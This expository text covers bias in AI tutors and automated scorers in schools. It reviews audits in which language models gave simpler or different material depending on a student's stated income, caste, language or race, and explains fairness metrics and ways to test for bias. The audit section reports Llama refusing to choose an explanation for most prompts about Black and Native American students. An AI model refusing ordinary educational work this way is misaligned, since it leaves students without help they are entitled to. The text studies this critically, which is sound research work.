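Suppose a tutor gives a harder explanation of the bell jar once it is at least 80% sure that a student understands why the bell goes silent. As in the district described earlier, 60% of fluent students and 30% of English learners do. Imagine that the tutor starts from those rates and updates them as knowledge tracing would, with a 0.2 chance of a lucky guess and a 0.2 chance of a slip:

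| Estimated chance that she understands | Fluent student | English learner |
|---|---|---|
| Before any answer | 60% | 30% |
| After one correct answer | 86% | 63% |
| After two correct answers | 96% | 87% |

When both students give the same correct answer to one question, the tutor gives the harder explanation to the fluent student but not to the English learner. The estimates are statistically sound, but this difference is a bias by the moral standard that equal work deserves equal treatment. A second correct answer would remove the difference if the tutor asks a second question.

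A language model doesn't do this calculation openly. The starting estimate it attaches to a phrase like "low-income" comes from its pretraining text and later training, and no developer sets it.

Whether a detail about a student is good evidence also depends on what it is used to infer. A student's home language gives some indication of which English words she can read, but very little of whether she understands sound. A tutor that shortens its sentences for an English learner is adapting to a need, but if it also drops the question about what carries the sound, it is using her home language as a measure of her knowledge of physics.

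### The earlier study and its measures

Weissburg and colleagues tested nine models for this kind of substitution, concentrating on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. Each prompt described a student by one of 27 characteristics, such as "low-income". The characteristics covered race, sex, disability, religion, national origin and income.

In the ranking task, the model received explanations of one subject at several levels of difficulty, in random order, and picked the best one for the student's "experience and prior knowledge". The mean choice value is the average level it picked. In the writing task, the model wrote its own explanation. The researchers used three standard readability formulas to estimate the American school grade needed to read it, and the mean grade level is the average of these estimates.

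Income produced the largest average bias, and sex and race the smallest. GPT-4o used apples and oranges to explain exchange rates to a low-income student, while its explanation for a high-income student assumed the student might be involved in international business. Other results went against stereotype, such as GPT-4o picking harder news articles for disabled students than for able-bodied ones, though it wrote simpler explanations for disabled students.

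Llama refused to choose an explanation for more than 90% of the prompts about "black" and "native american" students, but for less than 20% of those about any other group. Weissburg and colleagues left these refusals out of their bias scores, although getting no explanation is arguably worse than getting an easy one.

Their scores compare groups within a category such as income. For each group, they take its average F, subtract the category's mean and divide by the spread among its groups:

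Z = (F − mean) / standard deviation

Mean absolute bias is the average size of Z, ignoring its sign, and maximum difference bias is the highest Z minus the lowest. Three income groups with grade levels of 10.0, 10.3 and 10.6 get a mean absolute bias of 0.82 and a maximum difference bias of 2.45. Groups at 10.00, 10.03 and 10.06 get the same scores, so a school has to look at the grade levels themselves to judge whether a difference matters.

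### Two hundred invented students

In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) used the same two tasks but gave each invented student a full profile. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen 2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B.

Each Indian profile combined gender, caste category, income, disability, type of college, home area, school board and medium of instruction (the language used at the student's school). American profiles had race instead of caste, and type of school (public, private or charter) instead of school board and medium of instruction. The researchers sampled 100 of the 5,184 possible Indian profiles and 100 of the 4,860 American ones.

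For the ranking task, the models chose among five mathematics problems with solutions, from level 1 to level 5, in each of seven topics, once as the student's teacher and once as the student. For the writing task, they explained 21 mathematics problems and 50 problems from the Joint Entrance Examination, the national test for Indian engineering colleges, which covers physics, chemistry and mathematics. Every profile got the same problems, and no profile included a mark or any other record of what the student could do.

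The researchers report many differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores:

| Detail in the profile | Who got the more complex material | Size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Income | High-income students, in all four models | 0.21 to 0.81 |
| College | Students at the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs) and Ivy League universities | 0.17 to 0.46 |
| Disability | Able-bodied students in most models, disabled students in GPT-OSS-20B | up to 0.38 |
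| Medium of instruction | English-medium students, though not significantly in GPT-4o | 0.14 to 0.26 |
| Home area | Urban students | 0.10 to 0.32 |
| Caste, race, gender, school type | No significant difference in most conditions | |

The income effect is small at the lower end of its range. GPT-4o-mini's explanations of the entrance-exam problems averaged grade level 11.11 for high-income Indian students and 10.68 for low-income ones (d = 0.21). If the scores follow a bell curve, a random explanation for a high-income student would be more complex than a random one for a low-income student about 56% of the time. At d = 0.81, Qwen's effect size in the ranking task, the figure would be about 72%.

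Gupta and colleagues describe medium of instruction as the largest single effect in India, but income and home area both had larger effects by Cohen's d. Their description fits the extremes better. English-medium profiles made up 63 of the 100 profiles but received all of the most complex tenth of the Indian mathematics explanations.

Race alone rarely mattered, but students at historically Black colleges and universities got simpler explanations than Ivy League students (d = 0.28). The college might be acting as a proxy for race, or the difference might reflect attending any college outside the Ivy League, since community college students faced a similar gap (d = 0.24).

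The best evidence that the models adapted to more than ability comes from the IITs. IIT students all passed the same highly competitive entrance exam, which also supplied the problems, so a tutor adapting to ability would have had good reason to treat them alike. Yet the models' explanations were about 0.9 grade levels simpler for students with low or middle incomes from disadvantaged castes than for high-income students from privileged castes.

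### Whether disadvantages compound

In the audit, the gap between the most privileged and the most marginalised profiles was 2.55 grade levels when all the details varied together. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the joint effect of disadvantages is larger than the separate effects would predict.

Biases compound only if their joint effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects, so a large gap between extreme profiles doesn't establish compounding. Suppose that high income, an elite college and English-medium schooling each independently add 0.4 grade levels to the complexity of the text. A student with all three advantages then gets text 1.2 levels more complex than a student with none, without any compounding. The gap grows further with each such advantage that researchers add to the profiles.

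In one comparison, the combined gap for income and college was larger than the sum of the separate gaps. Explanations averaged grade 11.26 for high-income IIT students and 10.11 for low-income students at state government colleges, a gap of 1.15. GPT-4o-mini's separate gaps were 0.43 for income and roughly 0.35 for college, or about 0.8 together. These figures come from different analyses, so the excess is only approximate.

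The results for caste and disability fit the theory less well. Disability lowered the grade level by 1.06 for students from the Scheduled Tribes, 0.74 for those in the General category, the most privileged, and 0.54 for those from the Scheduled Castes, who have historically faced severe discrimination. If disadvantages always compounded, the Scheduled Castes would have had a larger penalty than the General category. The effect of one detail seems to depend on the others, in ways that testing them one at a time would miss.

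### What a grade level measures

The readability formulas consider only the wording of an explanation. The best known, Flesch-Kincaid, is

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Two explanations of the bell jar experiment can contain the same physics but differ by about six grades in reading level. "The pump has taken out the air. The shaking has nothing to travel through" has a Flesch-Kincaid grade level of 2.3, while "Because the pump has removed the air, the vibration has no medium through which to propagate" has a grade level of 8.4.

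An example from the audit shows that the score can be a poor measure of quality. A lamp and a capacitor are connected in series to a 200-volt alternating supply, with 100 volts across the lamp, and the student must find the phase angle between the current and the supply voltage. Qwen's explanation for a high-income IIT student scored 18.66, and its explanation for a disabled, low-income student from a rural area scored 8.42. The first, "college-level" explanation contains a mistake. It subtracts 100 from 200 to get the capacitor's voltage, but the lamp and capacitor voltages peak at different moments and don't simply add up, so the correct figure is √(200² − 100²), or about 173 volts. The mistake does not affect the final answer of 60 degrees, which is correct.

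The researchers had capped both replies at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). The simpler explanation used so many of them to define capacitors and phase angles that it reached the limit before finishing the solution. The low-income student would have missed the answer, which is a clearer harm than shorter sentences.

Simpler wording may also be better for some learners, such as a student who learned physics in Hindi and might follow the grade 8 version more easily. Gupta and colleagues make no claim about which level teaches best. They object that the models inferred a need from a description without any evidence of it.

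The ranking task avoids much of this difficulty, because its levels describe how hard the mathematics is. In the student role, Qwen picked problems 0.83 of a level above average on the five-level scale for high-income Americans. In the other three models, no income group was more than 0.19 of a level from the average in either country. So there is good evidence that Qwen gave poorer students easier mathematics. The evidence is weaker for the other models, whose effects on wording were clearer.

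The prompts also matter, because they asked for an explanation suited to the student's "background and learning level" but described only the student's background. A model following this instruction therefore had only identity to adapt to. Weissburg and colleagues compare their set-up to a first conversation, before the tutor has seen any of the student's work. A tutor with a month of quiz results might rely on identity much less. But a school that writes "adapt to the student's background" into a system prompt is giving the same instruction.

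### How a stated identity changes feedback

A description can change more than reading level. Experiments on essay feedback show some of the other effects, though their numbers can't be applied to science or mathematics.

Tan and colleagues had four models comment on the same 600 eighth-grade essays, with and without a sentence in the prompt about the writer. When the prompt described an English learner, the comments contained more words like "spelling", "verb" and "tense" and fewer like "evidence" and "reasoning". The 20 words most typical of this feedback rose from 4.9% to about 8.7% of the words counted. The researchers had chosen those words because the models used them more under that prompt, so some rise was inevitable and only its size is informative.

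Students described as Hispanic also got more comments about their English, although the prompt said nothing about their language skills. Students described as Black, Asian or female got more praise and less criticism than white or male students with the same essays. A readability formula would probably miss both differences. In the bell-jar lesson, a similarly biased tutor would correct "can not go" and never ask what carries the shaking to the ear.

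The stated descriptions often had about ten times the effect of the writers' real characteristics. Names alone, such as Lakisha or Juan, had smaller and less consistent effects. For these models, at least, the profile a school writes seems to matter more than what the model can infer about the student.

The results for gender were more mixed. Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, told six models that an essay came from John at a boys' school, Emily at a girls' school or Alex at a mixed one. The feedback changed significantly in GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini and Llama-3-8B, but not in Gemini 2.5 Pro or two DeepSeek models. The effect was about a third as large in GPT-5 mini (d = 0.20) as in GPT-4o mini (d = 0.62).

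Du and colleagues also swapped gendered words inside the essays. Changing male words to female ones altered the feedback of all six models, while the reverse change had no clear effect. Part of the first result may come from feedback that repeats the changed words, which counts as different even if the advice is the same. For example, after a swap turned an essay about "Seagoing Cowboys" into one about "Seagoing Cowgirls", GPT-4o mini's feedback praised the writer's passion for the Cowgirls.

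### Newer models and products in schools

The models in these audits are no longer the strongest, but their biases still matter while students use them. Education Week (2026) noted that Tan and colleagues had left out the newest models, and that those they tested commonly underlie school tools such as MagicSchool and School AI.

*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, September 2026) is an audit that comes closer to real tutoring. It had five tutors, including GPT-5-mini, teach mathematics, physics and chemistry to a student simulated by another language model. The tutor's prompt gave the student's gender, immigration background, first language or family income, while the simulated student's instructions stayed the same. A third model judged whether each reply identified the student's mistake, withheld the answer, broke the problem into steps, offered a next step and corrected errors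 in a suitable tone.

The largest differences were in physics, for first language and immigration. Zhao and colleagues measure a difference by r, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when neither group has the advantage. For first language in physics, it averaged 0.28 in a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 0.21 in GPT-5-mini. Income and gender made less difference, though the income results in the reading-level studies might suggest the opposite.

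These averages ignore the sign of r, so they don't show which group got the better teaching. They would also be above zero for a perfectly fair tutor. If two groups' scores differed on only 50 questions, in random directions, the size of r would average more than 0.1 by chance, which is above the level that Zhao and colleagues treat as meaningful. GPT-5-mini answered only 150 physics questions, and the two groups probably tied on many of them. The 0.28 is harder to attribute to chance than the many values just over 0.1, such as the average of 0.14 for names alone in physics.

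TutorRL-7B is a version of Qwen2.5-7B that its developers trained further with rewards for good teaching. The extra training made its tone in physics depend less on the student's description. But the first-language difference grew in all three subjects, including from 0.07 to 0.14 in mathematics, so rewarding good teaching on average evidently doesn't ensure that every group gets it.

There is less evidence on finished products. Zhao and colleagues cite Vinodh, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating an AI Tutor for Bias Across Different Foundation Models*, as having documented bias in a commercial tutor. *Investigating Racial Bias in AI-Powered Math Assessments*, by the tutoring organisation UPchieve, found no statistically significant racial bias in AI-generated scores, but it did find that the models were unreliable and sensitive to prompt wording. UPchieve suspects that a model could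 pass a test for racism and still produce biased results.

In a test of AI tools for teachers, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for children, asked Google Gemini and MagicSchool for plans to manage disruptive students, changing only the names. CSBA's *Research highlights areas of concern with AI teacher assistants* reports that the researchers requested plans for 50 white and 50 Black students. According to Education Week (2025), "Annie" tended to get strategies for calming the situation, whereas "Lakeesha" tended to get "immediate" responses. MagicSchool told Chalkbeat that it could not reproduce the problem and that it instructs users not to enter students' names (*AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans*, 2025).

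Leaving out names is sensible but doesn't solve the problem, because a tutor needs to know something about the student. Gupta and colleagues suggest offering explanations at several levels and letting students choose. The model then doesn't have to guess the right level, though a student who lacks confidence may choose the easy version every time. Schools could also replace labels with evidence. Instead of "English learner, low-income", the bell-jar student's profile could include "reads English at about a fifth-grade level; explained correctly with a drawing that sound needs a material". The tutor would then have a reason to shorten its sentences but not to make the physics easier.

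## Testing for bias and tracing it to a source

Gupta and colleagues gave tutors the same problems with different invented student profiles, so any consistent difference in the explanations had to come from the profiles. The source of a difference is harder to identify with real students, because English learners differ from fluent students in their vocabulary, their earlier schooling and the teachers who marked them, and any of these could explain a difference in scores. It makes sense to begin with tests that need only the tool's results and then move to tests that change something.

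### Who is in the test

An AI tool can pass a test because the test did not include the students it serves badly. This is evaluation bias, and evaluators can check for it by counting how many students from each group were in the test.

Suppose the bell-jar tool's makers hold back 400 answers for testing, and 14% of them, or 56, come from English learners. If top scores are as rare among these answers as on the median question in California's science test, only about two deserve the full 2 points. Two answers are too few to show whether the scorer recognises an excellent answer in learner English. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by shrinking only their training data and keeping the full test set of about 30,000 answers per question.

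The evaluator should also count the students whose group nobody recorded. In the mathematics data that Dang and colleagues used, 71% of students had no record of eligibility for free school meals or similar support, so the comparison of poorer students with their classmates covered only 6,787 of the 23,795 students in the test. If schools that keep such records differ from those that don't, the result may not apply to the other students.

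Counting says nothing about whether the marks are right. A perfectly representative test with biased ground truth still passes a biased scorer.

### Comparing errors by group

Many tools give each student a probability, such as the chance that she needs help, and a school picks a cut-off above which it acts. A lower cut-off catches more of the students who need help but wrongly flags more of the others. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share caught against the share wrongly flagged at every possible cut-off. The AUC, used earlier to compare models, is the area under this curve.

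Two groups can have the same AUC and still get different service:

| Share of other students wrongly flagged | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent students in need whom the tool catches | 60% | 70% |
| English learners in need whom the tool catches | 40% | 80% |

If straight lines join these points to the corners of the graph, both curves have an AUC of 0.70. But if a school can accept wrongly flagging at most 20% of the students in each group who don't need help, it will find 60% of the fluent students who need help and 40% of the English learners who do.

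Gardner, Brooks and Baker (2019), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis*, proposed a measure that doesn't let such differences cancel out. The absolute between-ROC area, or ABROCA, is the area between the two groups' curves:

ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC_b(t) − ROC_c(t)| dt

ROC(t) is the share of students in need whom the tool correctly flags when it wrongly flags a share t of the others, b is the baseline group, and c is the comparison group. In the example, the fluent students' curve is higher until t reaches one third, and the English learners' curve is higher after that. Each of the two regions between the curves has an area of about 0.033, so ABROCA is about 0.067.

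Gardner and colleagues rebuilt five published models that predict who will drop out of an online course, and compared their performance for men and women on 44 courses. They used ABROCA, the area between the two groups' ROC curves, which is zero when the curves are identical. The models' average ABROCA ranged from 0.018 to 0.035. The most accurate model, a classification tree, had a lower ABROCA than three of the others, so accuracy and equal performance did not always conflict. The model with the lowest ABROCA had an average AUC of only 0.558, where 0.5 is chance. A low ABROCA can accompany poor predictions, because a model that guesses at random performs equally badly for both groups and has an ABROCA near zero.

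ABROCA has no sign, so it doesn't show which group is worse off. Like AUC, it also doesn't detect when a tool overestimates everyone in one group by the same amount.

### How many students an error comparison needs

ABROCA counts every difference between the curves as positive, so random variation in a small sample can only push it up. Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated a model that was equally accurate for two groups of equal size. The median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 test cases, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. The flagging tool's ABROCA of 0.067 would therefore not be unusual in a test of 100 students, even if the tool were equally accurate for both groups.

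Borchers (2025), in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, proposes shuffling the group labels among the students many times and recalculating ABROCA after each shuffle. If shuffled labels rarely produce a value as large as the real one, the real value is unlikely to be due to chance. The test needs a lot of data, though. With balanced groups and 1,000 test cases, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the groups' AUCs were at least 0.1 apart. For a difference of 0.05, even 2,000 cases were too few. When one group made up only 10% of the sample, the test had little chance of detecting even the larger difference with 2,000 cases. A study of ordinary size that finds no bias may therefore have been too small to detect it.

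Dang and colleagues applied the shuffling test to 3.1 million test predictions, and the gap between poorer students and their classmates was larger than chance would explain for all four neural networks. They also looked at 195 topics separately for AKT, the most accurate network. The median ABROCA per topic was 0.029, compared with 0.018 expected by chance. On the worst topic, ABROCA was 0.122, more than five times the overall figure, so an evaluator who checked only the overall figure would have missed how large the gap was on that topic.

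Testing many groups and models can make chance differences look like bias. Dang and colleagues made 44 comparisons. Even if no real differences had existed, about two would have looked significant at the usual 5% level. In their data from the Open University, the gaps by age looked significant for every network, but none remained so after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

The result of a bias test can also depend on how the evaluator defines a correct answer. The Open University data record marks out of 100, so the researchers had to choose a threshold for counting an answer as correct. The networks predicted significantly differently for men and women with a threshold of 40 or 70, but not with 60. For students from poorer areas, there was a significant gap at 40 but not at 70. Someone who tried only one threshold could have reported any of these results in good faith.

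### When fairness criteria conflict

Even with unlimited data, an evaluator can get opposite verdicts from two reasonable measures of error. Suppose a tool flags students who need help. In both groups it catches 80% of those students and wrongly flags 20% of the others. Half of group A needs help, and a fifth of group B:

| Per 100 students | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Need help | 50 | 20 |
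| Need help and get a flag | 40 | 16 |
| Don't need help and get a flag | 10 | 16 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 50% |

The tool makes errors at the same rates in both groups, yet a teacher should trust a flag much less in group B. Chouldechova published the reason in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). For any tool and any group,

wrong-flag rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × catch rate

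where p is the share of the group that needs help (its base rate) and v is the share of flags that are right. For A this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and for B 0.25 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.2. To make 80% of flags right in group B as well, while still catching 80% of those in need, the tool would have to wrongly flag only 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% of the others. The wrong-flag rates would then differ between the groups.

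Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a general version for tools that give probabilities. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration: among students in each group who get a score of 0.7, 70% need help, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: students who need help get the same average score in both groups.
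- Balance for the negative class: students who don't need help get the same average score in both groups.

No method can meet all three unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The proof takes only a few lines. Let y be the average score of students who need help and x the average score of the rest. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal its base rate p, so

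p·y + (1 − p)·x = p

With p = 0.5 this becomes y = 1 − x, and with p = 0.2 it becomes y = 1 − 4x. The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, but the two equations both hold only when x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction.

This conflict matters more in practice when base rates are further apart. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) treats the theorem's practical importance as overstated, citing work on 18 real datasets in which many models came close to meeting the conflicting criteria. That is compatible with the proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that a tool can nearly meet all three conditions only when prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. If 25% of group A and 20% of group B needed help, the same tool's flags would be right 57% and 50% of the time, a gap many schools would accept. They probably would not accept the gap that base rates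 of 50% and 20% would produce.

The school has to choose based on what a flag leads to. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal rates of missed cases may matter most when a positive result only triggers a second look. That fits an offer of free tutoring, because the 16 students in group B who were flagged unnecessarily lose little. If a flag moved students into a slower course, the share of flags that are correct would matter more.

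The evaluator should also check how the school decided who "needs help". If teachers had overlooked many struggling students in group B, correcting the records might bring the base rates closer together and reduce the conflict.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) argues that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify that a model is fair, however many criteria it includes.

### Comparing score gaps

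If a tool awards points, the evaluator can compare mean score gaps to detect errors that are mostly in one direction. For example, the bell-jar tool made three errors on English learners' answers, and all three scores were too low.

Three errors are weak evidence, however. If the tool were equally likely to err upwards and downwards, three errors would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time. If the test included 200 English learners and the tool made 30 errors, all downwards, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

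Results can also change when developers retrain the same model, because training starts from random numbers. *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) describes a scorer trained ten times and reports its lowest, highest and average agreement with human markers. Evaluators should report score gaps the same way.

Averages can also hide errors. If a scorer marks clumsy answers too low and long answers too high within the same group, the errors can cancel out. The comparison also cannot detect bias in the human scores, which Guo and colleagues used as their baseline.

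### Relating errors to something irrelevant

An evaluator can also look for what the wrongly scored answers have in common. The spacewalk study by Feser and Tschisgale did this with a model of the form

log-odds(score too low) = a + b × (physics mark) + c × (language rating)

If c is zero, language quality makes no difference when the physics is equal. A negative c, such as the −0.88 for GPT-4.1, means weaker language makes underscoring more likely.

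This test doesn't require anyone to know which students are English learners. It also finds fluent speakers who lose marks for writing badly, whom a comparison of groups would miss. But it finds only the irrelevant features that somebody thought to measure, and it can't fully separate language from content. Separating them requires changing the language while keeping the physics the same.

### Swapping one detail

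In a substitution test, the evaluator changes one detail, such as a name or a line in the student's profile, keeps everything else the same and runs the tool again. Language models can give different replies to identical prompts, so each version needs several runs. If the replies still differ consistently between versions, the detail caused the difference.

Repeating a test many times doesn't make up for poorly chosen test details. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) tested how language models respond to start-up pitches from founders of different genders and origins. It ran each of 216 combinations of name, degree and university 25 times, for 5,400 runs per model test. But it used only three names for each gender within each origin, and nobody checked what people thought the names signalled. One unusual name could therefore distort a third of a group's results.

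A name also suggests several things about a person at once. *AgentFairBench* (2026) compared what names suggest to people and to language models. People read names associated with Black Americans as lower in social status 56% of the time, and some models did so far more often. No model read a name associated with white Americans that way. Some models also rated the Black-associated names as less familiar. If an AI tutor replies differently when only the name changes from Emily to Lakisha, it may be responding to race, apparent poverty or an unfamiliar word. An evaluator could narrow down the cause by stating the same family income in both prompts.

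A model can pass a bias test that swaps one demographic detail and still fail a test that swaps another. In *HALF* (2025), GPT-4.1 took the role of a student and chose questions at different levels of difficulty. It showed no measurable bias by gender but some by ethnicity.

Substitution tests only how the tool responds to a label, which is its main weakness because real students differ in more than their labels. If a school deletes "English learner" from the profile, the tutor will pass a test that swaps the label, but the student will still write "shaking can not go to ear". To test how the tutor responds to that wording, the evaluator has to rewrite the answer, as Jadhav and colleagues did. Rewriting can accidentally change the content, as it did in the dialect study by Siedahmed and colleagues, so a physics teacher who doesn't know which version is which should confirm that both deserve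 the same mark.

Even a well-controlled test shows only which input the tool responds to, not whether that response comes from pretraining text, student answers or the prompt.

### Retraining with one ingredient changed

People with access to a model's training data and code can change one part of either, retrain the model and test it on the same students. When Dang and colleagues removed the question-difficulty component from AKT, for example, ABROCA fell from 0.023 to 0.018.

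Retraining the full network from three random starting points changed its ABROCA by no more than 0.0003, which suggests that the difference of 0.005 did not come from the starting point. In the Open University data, the starting point alone changed the gender gap by up to 0.0034, so a change of that size there would not be evidence of a real difference.

The amount of training data is easy to vary. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) divides the difference in error between two groups into three parts. Variance is error from having too little data, bias in this technical sense is error from a model that is too simple, and noise is error that the inputs can't resolve. Suppose the bell-jar scorer's error rate is higher for English learners than for fluent students, by 12 percentage points with 500 training answers, 8 with 1,000 and 5 with 2,000. Variance is then a likely cause, and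 the makers should collect more answers. If the difference stays at 12 points with more answers, they should look at the model, the features or the marks.

Poor features can cause this kind of persistent gap. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) found that, for linear models, gaps caused by noisy features don't shrink with more data or with a separate model for each group. One remedy is for the tool's makers to measure the feature more than once, so they can estimate the noise and correct for it.

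Experiments in medical imaging show how to test labels for bias. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) measured how well a model outlined tumours in younger and older patients. The measured gap between the age groups was 40% larger using lower-quality labels than using the best available ones. Developers of an AI tool that scores science answers could check for a similar effect, without retraining the model, by having experts re-mark just the test answers.

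In the other experiment, from *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025), researchers deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the sick patients in one group as healthy. They trained ten models on these labels and ten on the correct ones, then tested all of them on correct labels. When a patient's group was hard to tell from the images, the bad labels did no significant harm, because the models learned the right pattern from the other group. As the groups became easier to tell apart, the models did worse on the mislabelled group.

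If the same holds for written answers, biased marks should do more harm when the answers reveal which group a student belongs to. Wang and colleagues found that English learners' writing often reveals this, but a two-line physics answer may reveal much less about a student's gender.

A newer technique estimates how much each training example contributed to what the model learned. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) uses it to look for wrong labels, with tests on handwritten digits and chest X-rays. Applying the technique to an AI scorer would require the student answers and marks used to train the scorer, which outsiders rarely have.

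Retraining a model can identify only the causes of bias that someone thinks to vary. If every marker followed a rubric that required the word "medium", replacing half the markers would not change the bias, because the new markers would follow the same rubric.

### Why one gap fits several sources

Suppose the bell-jar tool gives credit to 50% of fluent students and 35% of English learners. Three different histories could have produced these figures:

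- Missed lessons: only 35% of English learners understand sound. The teachers marked them correctly, and the tool copied the marks.
- Harsh marking: 50% understand, but teachers denied credit to three in ten of those who did (0.5 × 0.7 = 35%), and the tool copied the marks.
- Too few examples: 50% understand and the teachers credited all of them, but the tool misses three in ten.

Comparing the tool's scores with the marks can identify a shortage of examples, because only that cause makes the two differ. Missed lessons and harsh marking produce identical records of groups, marks and scores, so no calculation on those records can tell them apart. The school would need new evidence, for instance from asking the students to explain the bell aloud.

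Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, showed why fairness measures based only on observed data can't determine conclusively whether a tool is fair. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) gives the example of university admissions, where the same data could arise whether gender affected decisions directly or affected only which department people applied to. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) cites a theorem that observed data alone almost never reveal what would have happened to the same people under different conditions. An evaluator therefore has to change something and observe the effect, know how the makers built the tool, or rely on a stated assumption.

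| Symptom | Candidate sources | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| The tool scores a group lower than human markers do | Too few examples; an objective that favours the majority; associations from pretraining | Retrain with more of the group's answers, then with equal weight for each group; rewrite answers and rescore them |
| The tool and the markers show the same gap | Unequal teaching; biased marks; a rubric that rewards vocabulary | Get evidence that needs little writing, such as an oral or practical task; re-mark with a revised rubric |
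| The tool works in testing but fails in one school | Students missing from the test; a feature that means something else there | Have teachers mark a sample from that school; retrain without the feature |
| A tutor's reply changes with the student's profile | The tutor's prompt; the model's own associations | Run the same swap with a neutral prompt, then on another model |
| The gap remains when makers delete the group column | A proxy; a real difference in outcomes | Replace the proxy with the fact behind it; compare predictions with outcomes in each group |
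| A group leaves practice too early | One learning rate for all; a mastery threshold that is too low | Estimate a rate for each student; raise the threshold and retest later |
| A gap appears in one audit and not the next | Chance; a new version of the model | Shuffle the group labels; rerun both audits on one version |

More than one source may be at work, so a test that removes half the gap has found only part of the answer.

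### What stands in the evaluator's way

Most group comparisons require data on who belongs to which group, and *Perception-Driven Bias Detection in Machine Learning via Crowdsourced Visual Judgment* (2025) notes that such data may be missing or too sensitive to use. Gardner and colleagues had no record of gender, so they guessed it from first names and left out anyone whose name was ambiguous. This was enough to demonstrate the method, but nobody can guess disability or family income from a name without relying on stereotypes.

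Privacy rules also make testing for bias harder. In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act limits what schools can disclose from students' records without consent, though it has exceptions for some contractors and studies. A company may have the tool's scores while the school has the data on students' backgrounds. The school can compare scores across groups itself and share only totals, but a total for four students may reveal who they are.

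Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026), in *Beyond “Biased or Not”*, warn that collecting more data on marginalised students takes away some of their privacy. Their simulations show why evaluators still want the data. They gave a model the same 10% error rate for everyone and compared a group of 10 students with the other 990. In the middle 90% of runs, the gap in wrong-flag rates ranged from 11.5 points in the small group's favour to 18.8 points against it. Only about seven of the ten students could be wrongly flagged, so each wrong flag moved the group's rate by about 14 points.

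A tool can also look more accurate for a small group than it is. If it flags 10% of the students it shouldn't, and a group has only five such students, a test on that group will find no wrong flags 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025) found in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* that sample size alone distorts common classification measures, especially in comparisons between groups of very different sizes.

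Combining student characteristics quickly makes groups small. Of 2,000 test answers, 280 might come from English learners, 140 of those from girls, and 14 of those from girls who also have a disability. Invented profiles avoid this shortage, but they can't show how a tool treats real writing by girls in that last group. Choi and colleagues recommend using at least two measures and reporting a range of plausible values for each gap. They also want researchers to estimate how biased a tool is instead of asking whether it is biased.

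Evaluators can test closed commercial models only from the outside. A school can compare errors, swap details and rewrite answers, but it can't retrain the model or read its training data. If an AI tutor simplifies its physics for English learners even with a neutral prompt, the school will know the fault lies in the model but not which stage of training caused it.

The provider may also change the model after the audit, so the results no longer apply to the model in use. Jadhav and colleagues cite work on student selection in which the size and even direction of the bias differed between versions of a model. A school can keep a fixed set of test answers and prompts, record the model version with each result, and rerun the set whenever the version changes. This will narrow down when a new bias appeared, but it won't identify the source.

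## Putting the tool into classrooms

Even a well-built and well-tested tool can give biased results once a school starts using it. The students may differ from those who supplied the training answers, the school may use the scores for a purpose the makers didn't intend, or teachers may misread them. Three randomised trials of AI tutors, all published in 2026, also show that students can differ widely in how they use such a tool and how much they benefit from it.

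### When the students change

Suppose the bell-jar scorer's training answers came from a district whose textbook says that sound needs a "medium". A second district, whose textbook says "carrier", buys the scorer. It is right about 90% of ordinary answers but only half of those that use the unfamiliar word, which appears in 30% of the new district's answers. Its accuracy there is

0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.78

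Every student in the second district may be fluent in English, so a check on English learners alone would miss the problem. If the district's teachers marked 100 local answers, they would probably find an error rate between 14% and 30%. A sample that size is large enough to show that the advertised 10% doesn't apply to the district, but too small to compare small groups of students.

In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London describe transfer context bias using the example of a healthcare system moved from a research hospital to a rural clinic. If the system assumes the clinic has the hospital's resources, it will make poor decisions there. A practice program that assigns laboratory work would go wrong in the same way at a school without a laboratory.

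A language-model tutor can probably handle both "medium" and "carrier", but its replies still have to suit the class. Before the trial in Sierra Leone, trainers showed teachers how to include the students' grade and country in their prompts so that the tutor's replies would be at the right level.

### Practice scores on a report card

A wrong score in a practice program usually leads to one unnecessary exercise for a student, and her next answer can correct the score. But if the school uses the scores to calculate a term grade, the mistake stays on her record.

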